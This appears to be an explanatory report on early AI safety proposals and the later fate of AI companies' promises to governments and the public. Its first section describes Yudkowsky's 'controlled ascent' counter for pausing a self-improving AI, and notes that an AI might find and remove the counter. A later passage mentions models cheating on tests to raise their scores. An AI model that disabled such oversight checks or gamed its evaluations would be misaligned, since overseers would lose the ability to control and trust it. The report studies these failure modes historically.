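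He counted instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who he thought were the most likely to solve the problem. He also expected friendliness to take less than a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI, so a careless rival would save little time by skipping it. The institute hoped to hire a "Friendship Evangelist" who could sign confidentiality agreements and advise other projects.

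### A program with goals it can question

Yudkowsky envisioned a *seed AI*, a system that programmers design to improve itself. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next, and it might eventually surpass human intelligence in a *hard takeoff* lasting weeks or hours. It might then invent molecular nanotechnology and gain almost unlimited physical power.

Some of the guidelines' assumptions about AI were a safety margin. An engineer who designs a bridge assumes far more traffic than anyone expects, most of it heavy trucks. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to be similarly pessimistic and assume that they couldn't switch the system off and would get no second chance after a serious mistake. But he also thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome. A slow takeoff would show that this forecast was wrong, but not that the safety margin was foolish.

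The AI would have a top-level goal and would value everything else only as a means to it. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat what the programmers told it as evidence about the right goal, rather than have them fix the goal permanently. They might get it wrong, and an AI that was certain of its goal would have no reason to accept a correction. For example, programmers might tell a traffic-control system to keep cars moving, and later say that they had really meant it to prevent accidents. A system that was uncertain of its goal would treat the second instruction as better information, rather than as an obstacle to a fixed goal, provided it believed that the programmers usually knew what they wanted.

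In the book, Yudkowsky warned against making AI by undirected evolution instead of designing it. Researchers might, for example, copy a program many times, change each copy at random, keep the copies that play chess best, and repeat. Features that don't help to win would tend to disappear, including any concern for people. The program might acquire an instinct for protecting its pawns but none for protecting its own memory, which no chess opponent attacks. Yudkowsky could think of no way to make this process acceptably safe.

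### Fifty thousand unapproved improvements

The most concrete safeguard in the book is *controlled ascent*, which slows a self-improving AI so that the people working on its goals can catch up. They might fall behind because the timing of takeoff would depend on computing power and on how well the AI could rewrite its code, not on whether anyone had finished making it friendly.

Yudkowsky's example of the problem was Eurisko, an earlier program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that improved its own rules of thumb. When Lenat first ran it, the only thing preventing a hard takeoff was that the program was incapable of one. Manhattan Project physicists had written a paper showing that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but as far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had considered Eurisko a risk.

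In a simple system, controlled ascent needs little more than a counter that rises by one whenever the system improves itself, for example by creating a new rule of thumb or successfully adjusting a setting. Programmers can press a switch to approve the changes made up to half an hour earlier, which removes them from the count.

Suppose the system normally makes 1,000 improvements a day. It might send the programmers an early alert at 10,000 unapproved improvements. At 50,000 it stops trying to improve itself and calls them. Some learning may continue automatically, so it has a little leeway before it saves its state and shuts down at 51,000.

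A team that approves the day's changes every evening would never notice the limit. If everyone went on holiday for two weeks, about 14,000 changes would pile up, enough to trigger an alert but not a halt. If the count were zero when everyone went home at six in the evening, and the system suddenly started making 10,000 changes an hour, it would halt at eleven that night. If it somehow continued at the same rate, it would shut down six minutes later. Programmers who were present and liked what they saw could keep approving the changes and let it run at full speed.

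The system has to check the count after every improvement, because Yudkowsky thought it might improve a great deal in an hour on a fast computer. He expected nearly every alarm to be false, meaning that no takeoff would follow. But he still thought the counter would be useful, because programmers who leave a system running overnight should be able to recognise it in the morning.

He acknowledged the counter's limitations. It tracks the number of improvements but not their quality, so a brilliant redesign counts the same as a small adjustment. An AI might also reach general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements, or it might find the counter in its code, mistake it for a bug and remove it.

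A more intelligent AI might see no reason to stop improving itself, so it would have to agree with the rule. Yudkowsky proposed teaching it that too much self-improvement without outside guidance could make it unfriendly. In his example, the AI values further growth at +1,000 under normal conditions, −100 after the first limit and −10,000 after the second, so its own goals lead it to stop. For an AI of middling intelligence, separate emergency code would shut it down at 51,050 if its goals had failed to stop it. But an AI that could work out for itself why it should slow down would probably be safe enough not to need the rule. Yudkowsky thought a less mature AI could still accept the reason on its programmers' word.

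Competition was another weakness, because a less careful rival would overtake the project unless any pause was short compared with its lead. The approval switch could fail too, since it showed only that somebody had pressed it, and a team in a hurry could approve 50,000 changes without reading any of them.

The counter resembles an if-then commitment, with a measurable limit and a fixed response. Its advantage is that the response is automatic, so no executive has to decide during a race whether to honour a promise, although a determined team could delete the code.

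### Hibbard's five-billion-dollar computers

In May 2003, Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, criticised Yudkowsky for worrying about the wrong people. Hibbard predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers owned by wealthy organisations, not on researchers' $5,000 desktops. He expected companies to give their AIs the goal of making profits, and governments to give theirs the goal of political and military power, whatever the researchers wanted. He was especially worried about AIs that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people.

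He also noticed that the guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them strictly, so a company could interpret them to suit itself. He proposed a public movement strong enough to make governments regulate AI, with an agency to monitor its development.

In his reply of 10 May 2003, Yudkowsky conceded that the definitions were unfinished but rejected most of the rest. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger was that someone would do it by accident. In his view, people who argued about which values an AI should have were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". An organisation that tried to build a superintelligence to serve its own narrow interests would not get what it wanted, because it wouldn't know how to give the AI that goal or any other.

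He agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but for a different reason. With enough computing power, people who didn't understand what they were doing might "brute-force" their way to AI, but they could not make it friendly the same way.

Yudkowsky then admitted that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written them themselves. Written rules would therefore be of little use. The biologists at Asilomar could tell a newcomer not to pipette by mouth, and the rule protected him whether or not he understood genetics. Yudkowsky had no equivalent rule for AI, and he doubted that even willing programmers would follow his method without a great deal of study.

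The two men also disagreed about how quickly AI would develop. Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher in the discussion, thought this was the main issue, because regulation and careful peer review would be possible only if AI improved gradually. On 26 May 2003, Hibbard wrote that he expected real machine intelligence to be decades away, and the Singularity to follow years or decades after that. He thought this would give the public time to notice, and that people would no more tolerate unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power.

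### One enforceable rule

Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would make things safer. He said nobody who favoured regulation had ever managed it. Hibbard replied on 29 May 2003 with a draft law. Any machine that learned and could perform more than a set number of operations per second, perhaps 10^15, would have to start with human happiness as its only goal. It would recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Uses such as scientific modelling could get exemptions after an inspection.

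He had thought about enforcement in more detail than the institute had. Computer chips are everywhere, but few factories make them, so governments could require manufacturers to make powerful chips that would stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate. In the strictest version, only a government project could build advanced AI. In a milder version, private projects could get licences, but they would have inspectors on their design teams, and the designers would have to prove their AI was safe. International bodies like the one for nuclear energy would coordinate the inspections.

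Yudkowsky criticized the goal rather than the inspections. He argued that an AI whose goal was to see happy faces could achieve it with a drug that produced euphoria, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", as he wrote in a message that Hibbard quoted in his reply of 30 May 2003. The AI would appear to behave well until it was powerful enough to replace people.

This was a strong objection. A system that tries hard to get a high score will tend to find any difference between the score and what its designers meant, and AI companies now regularly catch their models cheating on tests in this way. But the objection doesn't apply to Hibbard's licences or inspectors, which would work equally well with a better goal.

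### The AI that companies built

| | Yudkowsky, 2001–03 | Hibbard, 2003 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people make AI | Design a program with explicit goals | Build a system that learns from rewards | Train neural networks on vast amounts of data, then refine them with rewards |
| Who leads | Probably the most insightful researchers | Wealthy companies or governments | A few wealthy companies |
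| How AI improves | It rewrites its own code | It learns from experience | Researchers train new models with growing help from existing ones |
| Speed | Perhaps hours from takeoff to superintelligence | Years or decades from the first intelligent machines | Years of fast and accelerating progress |
| Contact with the public | None while the AI is young | Close relationships with huge numbers of people | More than a billion users |

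Hibbard's forecast has aged better, especially on ownership and the public. He was right that learning from rewards would matter and that AI would need much faster computers. His emphasis on chips has also held up. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, though mainly to hold back China rather than to check whether AI is safe.

He made mistakes as well. He believed that a machine could not reason intelligently about horses unless it connected the word "horse" with how horses look, sound, smell and feel, but language models learned to reason largely from text. A single high-end AI chip now exceeds his limit of 10^15 operations per second. And the public did tolerate lightly regulated AI, at least for the first few years that companies sold it.

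Yudkowsky's expected design, with goals written out as a hierarchy that programmers can inspect, has aged worst. Nobody wrote out such a hierarchy for today's leading models. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model scores well, and researchers only partly understand the result. The training method calculates which small changes will raise the score, so it is not blind like evolution, but it shares the chess tournament's weakness of reliably producing only what the score rewards. It is also close to what Yudkowsky meant by brute force, and he acknowledged in 2003 that his guidelines could not have made brute-force projects safe.

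The hard takeoff is more difficult to judge. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that great confidence in it was unreasonable in the early 2000s, because its supporters had not yet answered many possible arguments for a slower takeoff. Progress since then has taken years, not hours. But in a later essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that a two-year takeoff would still support his main argument, and nobody can yet rule out a takeoff of that length.

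AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies, including some of the code used to train their successors. The process still needs people, large data centres and long training runs, so it is much slower than a program editing itself overnight. Companies have written thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Yudkowsky's figure of 50,000 does not apply to such systems, but the problem behind it is now a practical one. If AI agents change code faster than people can review it, unapproved changes pile up, and the people in charge may be tempted to approve them unread.

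### From guidelines to a call to stop

No AI company or university laboratory appears to have adopted the guidelines, whereas Foresight's nanotechnology guidelines were adopted by at least one company, Zyvex. The controlled ascent rule is untested because nobody has built a system that could rapidly improve itself in the way Yudkowsky described.

The institute soon moved on to a new theory of what a friendly AI should want. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, welcomed the removal of the undefined words but thought the theory still neglected politics. The institute kept trying to solve the technical problem itself. Its later paper *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* still promoted Friendly AI and said that a restrictive global treaty would be very hard to enforce. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute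 (MIRI) in 2013. That year Yudkowsky summed up its mission as "just go do it", according to Open Philanthropy's record of a conversation about MIRI's strategy (2013).

By 2024 MIRI had changed its strategy and was telling policymakers and the public that nobody should build superintelligence. *MIRI's 2024 End of Year Update* (2024) says that building it before people were ready would probably cause an extinction-scale catastrophe, and that they were nowhere near ready. In 2001 Yudkowsky had called giving up AI "implausible to the point of impossibility", and in 2003 Hibbard, who disagreed with him about almost everything else, had thought so too.

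## What became of the early promises of AI researchers and companies?

Companies dropped or broke most of the promises that became expensive to keep. Google broke a promise it made when it bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and in 2025 it withdrew a later pledge not to build AI for weapons. The principles OpenAI published in 2026 omit its 2018 promise to help a safety-conscious rival. The main exception is Anthropic, which in 2026 refused to lift two limits on military use of its models and says the refusal has cost it billions of dollars.

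Some of the promises limited what customers, especially armed forces, could do with AI. Others were meant to stop developers from racing one another.

| Promise | What it required | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind purchase terms, 2014 | No military or surveillance use of DeepMind's technology | Broken |
| Google's AI Principles, 2018 | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates accepted norms | Withdrawn in February 2025 |
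| Anthropic's contract terms with the Pentagon | No fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans | Kept under pressure |
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Cooperation to avoid cutting corners on safety | Too vague to judge |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to success, and assist it | Probably untested, and missing from the 2026 principles |
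| Anthropic's alleged promise about the frontier | No releases that push AI capabilities forward | Disputed, with no published wording |

### DeepMind's terms

DeepMind was a London laboratory that hoped to build artificial general intelligence. When Google bought it in 2014, DeepMind's leaders obtained a promise that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. They also hoped an independent ethics board would govern how Google used the technology. TIME, which described these terms in August 2024, reported that the board met only once.

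Google soon replaced the board with a weaker, company-wide policy, the AI Principles of 2018. The 2014 promise ruled out every military use of DeepMind's technology. Under the principles, Google could sell AI to armed forces as long as it avoided weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. It could also build technology that might do harm if it decided the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

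DeepMind also lost the independence it would have needed to insist on the original terms. Its leaders tried and failed to get more autonomy in 2021, and in 2023 Google merged the laboratory with another of its AI teams. Google's cloud business sold DeepMind's technology to governments and armed forces, including Israel's Ministry of Defense.

In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a protest letter asking the laboratory's leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, to cut off military users, and to set up a body to keep them out in future. Three months later, four people familiar with the matter told TIME that Google had done none of this.

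Google said in its defence that its contract with Israel did not cover "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". That might satisfy the 2018 principles, but it doesn't show that Google kept the 2014 promise, which was not limited to weapons. Several employees also said Google could see little of what government customers did on its cloud, so it might not have known if they broke its rules.

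Google therefore broke the 2014 promise, unless the wording was much looser than TIME described. Few people were in a position to object, because Google had made the promise to DeepMind's leaders, who then became its employees.

### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's 2018 principles came out of staff protests against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon research project on using AI to help weapons systems identify targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the project and several resigned (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Google did not renew the contract.

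Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, listed the applications of AI that the company would not pursue. According to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), they included weapons designed to hurt people and technologies that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms".

The end of Google's work on Maven is good evidence that employees could make the company give up a contract, but little evidence that its written pledge had any effect, since the pledge came after the protest. A better test came in October 2018, when Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. The company said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the job, so the pledge may not have been what made it withdraw.

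On 4 February 2025 Google published new AI principles and dropped its earlier promises on weapons and surveillance. In June 2024, DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, had told staff that the laboratory would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, gave the company's reasons in a blog post. They cited a "global competition" for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead in AI. They also wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that "supports national security". The post did not mention the promises Google had removed, and a spokesperson asked about them referred reporters to the post. Hassabis had co-founded DeepMind and led it when Google accepted the 2014 terms.

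*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, calls this breaking a promise. "Withdrawing" seems more accurate for the weapons pledge, because Google changed its rules before making the deal that would most obviously have tested them. In that deal, made in April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Anyone who compared the old principles with the new ones could have foreseen a deal like this.

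Google's reasons are harder to assess. Someone who thinks democracies will need AI to defend themselves could sincerely conclude that the 2018 pledge was a mistake. But Hassabis and Manyika gave no evidence that AI weapons had become safer or that the original worries were wrong, whereas the NIH could point to experiments when it relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA. Google's main argument was about competition, and a pledge like this is only worth making if it holds up under competitive pressure.

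More than 600 employees signed an open letter against the 2026 deal. In May, DeepMind staff in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions, and one of their demands was the return of the old pledge. In a vote of one union's members at DeepMind, 98% backed the bid, but the staff as a whole had not voted. Current and former employees told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had left them with less bargaining power than in 2018. If protest was what enforced the pledge, this loss of bargaining power made the pledge easier to drop.

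### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic was not opposed to military work, but its contracts limited how the military could use its models. In a statement of 27 February 2026, the company said it was the first frontier AI company to put models on the US government's classified networks and that it had supported American forces since June 2024. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

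Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still banned them from using Claude, its AI model, for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes these two bans from a later court opinion.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense (the Trump administration calls it the Department of War), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. He threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

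A week later Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, described the refusal as "two narrow exceptions". He was proud of the company's work on intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and he said that the armed forces, not Anthropic, should make military decisions in the field. The company objected to autonomous weapons because, it said, AI was not yet reliable enough, so it might accept them one day. But it opposed domestic mass surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, and better technology would not change that.

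The government argued that the department, not a private company, must determine what its AI tools can safely do, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. This argument has some merit. Officials, unlike suppliers, answer to voters for how a country fights, and an army can't easily plan around software that might refuse to work. In the later appeal, Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

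These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which it did. OpenAI signed a deal on 28 February, and Nolan lists Google, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that accepted similar contracts. The same reasons are weaker grounds for calling an American company a security risk, and the courts have disagreed on that question.

### What the refusal cost

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. President Trump also banned the whole government from using them, and Hegseth said military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic.

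Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco paused the government-wide ban in March. In August she struck down one of the designations as "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to hear it.

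Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and hurt its reputation ahead of a planned share sale, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A company in a lawsuit has a reason to estimate its losses high. In March, when Anthropic wanted to reassure its customers, Amodei told them the designation would not affect the vast majority of them.

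The dispute may also have helped Anthropic with the public. Desmarais (2026) reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that some people boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude after OpenAI's deal, and that by April investors valued Anthropic at $800 billion, about the same as OpenAI. The net cost of Anthropic's refusal is therefore uncertain. But Anthropic could not have known in February how customers would react, and it kept its two bans despite a serious conflict of interest, with a $200 million contract at stake and a specific threat against it.

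The refusal probably did much less to limit the military's use of AI, since other suppliers were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. It also does not show that Anthropic keeps all its commitments, because the company dropped a commitment to pause development in certain circumstances that same year.

The form of the promise may have mattered as well as the company's resolve. Google could remove its pledge by editing a web page, without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic's bans were in contracts, so the customer had to ask for their removal, and once the request became an ultimatum, Anthropic's answer was bound to become public. Giving in then would have embarrassed a company that sells itself on safety.

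### Asilomar again

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers and others to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The meeting produced 23 principles for AI. Gizmodo reported that nearly 2,300 people had endorsed them.

The fifth principle was about racing: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." On the institute's website, Conn (2017) explained in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* that the first team to make a breakthrough would win money, prestige and market power, which gives every team a reason to hurry.

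The institute used the same venue as the biologists but did not follow their method. In 1975 the biologists matched particular experiments to particular precautions, and a funding agency soon made the rules compulsory. The AI principles contained nothing as definite as the biologists' ban on pipetting by mouth. AI also had no formal safety standards at the time, so it was unclear what would count as cutting corners.

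If a company planned six weeks of safety tests for a new model but finished in two after learning that a competitor would launch first, its critics would call this cutting corners. The company could reply that it had automated the tests, that two weeks was still longer than the industry average, and that it was always willing to cooperate with anyone who contacted it. The principle would not settle which side was right.

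Unlike an untested rule, the fifth principle plainly met the situation it was meant for, a race between companies. Google gave competition as a reason for rewriting its own principles. But nobody can say what following the fifth principle would have looked like. The number of signatures doesn't help either, because employees who endorsed the principles did not commit their employers to anything.

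The principles had some influence as a statement of concern, and California's legislature reproduced all 23 in a resolution. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) groups them with other principles that industry has promoted, and uses the history of biotechnology to criticise them.

### When would OpenAI have to step aside?

A year after the Asilomar meeting, OpenAI made a much more definite promise, to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and let it go ahead. It explained in its Charter that it was concerned about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

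OpenAI itself judges whether a rival meets the conditions. It would also have to decide early, because the suggested trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If a rival were going to succeed at the end of 2028, OpenAI would need to stop competing around the end of 2026, based on a forecast.

Anthropic is the obvious candidate. Former OpenAI employees founded it, it strongly emphasizes safety, and it is now a rival of about the same size. But the Charter's promise can only work if one company is clearly behind and admits it. If OpenAI gave Anthropic a 55% chance of success within two years and itself 65%, Anthropic would have passed the suggested trigger, but OpenAI would still expect to win and would carry on. If Anthropic had made the same promise and held the opposite view, it would carry on too. Both companies would be acting in good faith, and they would be in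 the race that the promise was supposed to prevent.

OpenAI could also use the condition about values to avoid keeping its promise. In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive wrote that power over superintelligence should not belong to "a small handful of companies". OpenAI could say that a rival that kept its strongest models to itself did not share this value, whatever its safety record.

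OpenAI has never announced that any project met the clause's conditions, so the clause is probably untested, though that is partly because it is so easy to deny that the conditions have been met.

For some years OpenAI treated the promise as important. In 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the promise, along with the cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Altman's five principles of April 2026 do not include it. In the closest passage, he expects "periods" in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. He does not commit OpenAI to this, and collaborating for a period is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the race.

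Altman promised in the same document to be open about "when, how, and why" the company's principles change. He did not mention the promise to step aside or explain its absence. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, when OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that the five new principles guide its work. So the company has not formally withdrawn the promise, but relying on it would be unwise.

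Stepping aside has also become far more expensive, because OpenAI would still have to pay for its computers if it stopped competing. In 2018, it was a non-profit research organisation with little to sell. Altman now describes a company that buys "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" and is pushing to build data centres all over the world.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

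Some critics say that Anthropic broke a promise not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. The complaint became common in March 2024, when the company released Claude 3 and reported that the largest version beat its competitors' models on most of the usual tests. Several people in the AI safety community, including an early investor, said they had understood from Anthropic's leaders that the company would not do this.

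In a March 2023 essay on its approach to AI safety, Anthropic said it generally did not publish its research on improving capabilities, to avoid speeding up AI progress. It also said that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

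By delaying, Anthropic gave up the chance to have a chatbot on the market before ChatGPT appeared that November. The company was describing what it had done so far and did not say it would always do the same, though a reader could reasonably have concluded that it meant to stay slightly behind the leaders.

In the same essay, Anthropic gave its main defence against the broader charge of racing. It argued that some safety research is only possible on the most capable models, so an organisation that cares about safety has to be able to work with them. This argument supports training such models more than selling them, although sales help to pay for the training. It also suggests that anyone who expected Anthropic to stay permanently behind was relying more on private conversations than on its published views. Without a record of those conversations, an outsider cannot tell whether its leaders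 made a promise or only described their plans at the time.

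## Did AI companies do what they promised governments?

AI companies partly kept their promises. The largest can point to public evidence for most of what they promised the White House in 2023, but many of the other signatories can't. In a second set of commitments, first agreed at Seoul in 2024, 20 companies promised to publish a safety framework, and 12 of them did.

### Eight promises to the White House

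On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* lists in full. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on each commitment. The last column of the table below gives the averages.

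| Commitment | Example of what it required | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Have staff and outside experts search major new models for dangers | 35% |
| Sharing information | Join a forum for sharing safety standards | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | Let only staff who need the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) have access to them | 17% or 23% |
| Outside reports of flaws | Reward people who report weaknesses | 34% |
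| Marking AI content | Watermark or label AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish safety evaluations for significant new models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | Advance safety and privacy research, and protect children | 55% |
| Helping society | Support AI research on problems such as cancer and climate change | 35% |

Where a July commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to models more powerful than any already released. A company that launched a model slightly weaker than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, did not have to publish a safety report on it. The version that other companies signed in September covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best model. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations covered "substantially the same issues".

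These commitments were still self-imposed guidelines, even though the White House coordinated them. Executives negotiated the terms with officials, no legislature authorised them, and there was no penalty for breaking them. Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) reproduces the White House document, which calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". An Associated Press report carried by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without naming anyone to do it. But the companies had a reason to take them seriously, because the administration was preparing an executive order and promising to pursue legislation.

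### How Wang and colleagues scored a promise

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. They then searched for documents that each company had published by 31 December 2024. Two team members independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. A company's overall score is the share of indicators it met, so OpenAI, which met 25 of the 30, scored 83%.

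One indicator comes from the promise to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". Anthropic discussed tools for managing access in its Responsible Scaling Policy but did not specifically say that it used them to restrict access to the weights, so it scored zero. It earned the other two points for protecting weights, for a total of 67%, because it had described its security practices and indicated that it had a programme against insider threats.

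The low scores for protecting model weights are weak evidence that the companies neglected security. Anthropic's zero means only that the researchers found no public statement that it restricts which employees can copy its weights. It would be surprising if it had no such restriction, since the weights are its most valuable asset. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did, and security teams have good reasons not to describe their defences.

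The average overall score was 52% in Wang and colleagues' published abstract, and 53% or 54% in other versions of the paper. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but had signed only five months before the cut-off. For protecting model weights, the abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero. The abstract counts Palantir among the zeros, but the detailed tables give Palantir full marks. That would leave ten companies at zero and raise the average to 23%, still the lowest of any commitment.

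The method can also overstate how well companies kept their promises. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI content, in many cases because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average score was 84%. Wang and colleagues also ignored leaks and press reports, so a company could keep its score even after journalists exposed a broken promise.

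The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, while the eight that joined in September scored 45%. The first group's two extra months can't explain much of this gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group was already doing. If so, the higher scores don't show that the commitments constrained those companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, might have tested their models for dangers anyway.

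Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* gave a more critical assessment a year after the first signing. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. OpenAI's reward scheme for reporting flaws excluded problems with its models, and Microsoft's excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Wang and colleagues, using evidence up to the end of that year, gave both companies full marks for outside reporting. The schemes may have improved in the meantime, but Stein-Perlman pointed out that the commitment was worded so vaguely that even a scheme with large exclusions arguably complied.

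### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI also announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI far more intelligent than people. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The promise was to the public, not to a government, but it was a much more specific version of the commitment to the White House to advance safety research.

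The team never got the computing power, people familiar with its work told Fortune (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). According to Quartz's summary of the reports, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and the team's allocation never came close to 20%. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and folded its work into other research (Goldman 2024). The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

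That percentage may exaggerate the shortfall, because OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of everything it would later own. If it had secured 100,000 chips by then and owned a million a few years later, the promised 20,000 would be only 2% of the new total. But that doesn't explain why the leaders kept refusing requests. OpenAI could say that the four years had not run out when it dissolved the team, and that it could still use the computing power for similar research elsewhere, but the people best placed to insist on the promise had left after ten months.

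None of this affected OpenAI's score. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for advancing AI safety research, which a company could earn by producing research or tools, regardless of how many chips it provided.

### The Seoul deadline

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached them. "In the extreme", the company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

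The companies left themselves several ways out, as the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows:

- Each company chose its own thresholds, with input from others "as appropriate", and judged for itself whether the remaining risk was acceptable.
- It could withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".
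- It could change its approach later, provided it explained the change and its reasons publicly.
- The commitments covered only models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, so a company that fell behind could say that none of its models counted.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the agreement but said governments would have to add regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

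METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows which signatories published something.

| What the company did | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework before 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, OpenAI |
| Published one between January and May 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
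| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

All twelve frameworks were public by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), so none of these companies was more than about three months late. xAI met the deadline only with a draft and did not publish a finished version until August.

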